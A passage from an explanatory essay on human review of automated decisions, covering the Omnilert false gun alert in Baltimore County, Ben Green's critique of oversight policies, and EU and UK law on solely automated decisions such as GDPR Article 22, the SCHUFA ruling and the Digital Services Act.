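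Omnilert's staff had already looked at the image and forwarded it, so this was its second human review. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* quotes a 90% confidence rating from the complaint. But the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, so the rating was not the chance that officers were needed.

The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training twice a year. Training is probably the weakest of these, because a principal who believes a student has a gun is unlikely to stop and recall a procedure. The district could instead send each alert only to the reviewers until they confirm it. If others must see it before then, a cancellation could replace the image on their screens, and police could check the alert's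 status before sending officers. Both measures would follow the principle in Omnilert's statement to WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled."

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies still make officials and the public feel safe, so governments adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, an agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

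The Baltimore County case supports both Green and his opponents. Reviewers had stopped nearly all of the thousands of alerts before they led to a police response, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that human oversight does not protect people. But a system whose alerts so rarely needed the police might never have been acceptable without the promise of review. The district relied on review thousands of times, and a single failure led to police holding four teenagers at gunpoint.

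The studies of experts are a second reply to Green, since they suggest that people correct software better when they know the task and care about the result. Lawmakers have also become more careful. The EU's AI Act requires developers to help the people overseeing a high-risk system stay aware of automation bias. That requirement is only a modest answer to Green, because knowing about a bias doesn't give a reviewer more time or better information.

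Green opposes leaving decisions to the software. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public be able to review both claims before the agency adopts the algorithm. This seems right for a system like MiDAS. Testing the software on a few hundred cases and interviewing the claimants would very probably have shown how often it mistook an error for fraud. For a spam filter, the same procedure would take more work than preventing the mistakes is worth.

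### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

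Removing one beach photograph would probably not be significant enough. Closing an account on which someone's business depends might well be.

A company can't escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, finalised in 2018, require meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

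The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Without this ruling, neither company would have owed her a proper explanation, because SCHUFA made no decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

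The SCHUFA ruling matters for any company that sells scores to others. Suppose a vendor rates the fraud risk of new customers for 20 banks, and staff at one bank reject nearly everyone with a rating above 80. The vendor may then legally be making the decision, even though a bank employee clicks the button. The ruling did not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, but the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Banks that regularly look at other evidence and sometimes decide against the score are in a better position.

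Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform may remove the beach photograph automatically, but it must also let the owner complain free of charge for at least six months. Article 20(6) requires that appropriately qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and that the decisions are not made solely by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt. Some European users suspect that Meta's software rejects their appeals with no staff supervising it, which would break the rule. But it is unclear whether "supervision" means that a person must look at every complaint, and a platform with 88,000 complaints waiting would have a strong incentive to decide that it does not.

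Recent legal changes mostly give companies more freedom to automate. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Companies may now make significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. People keep the right to be informed, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a decision still counts as solely automated if its reviewer approves everything.

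The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, separately from its changes to the AI Act. Under its draft, an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. A lender could then automate its loan decisions without showing that its staff couldn't do the work. A rejected applicant could still ask for a person to look at the case.
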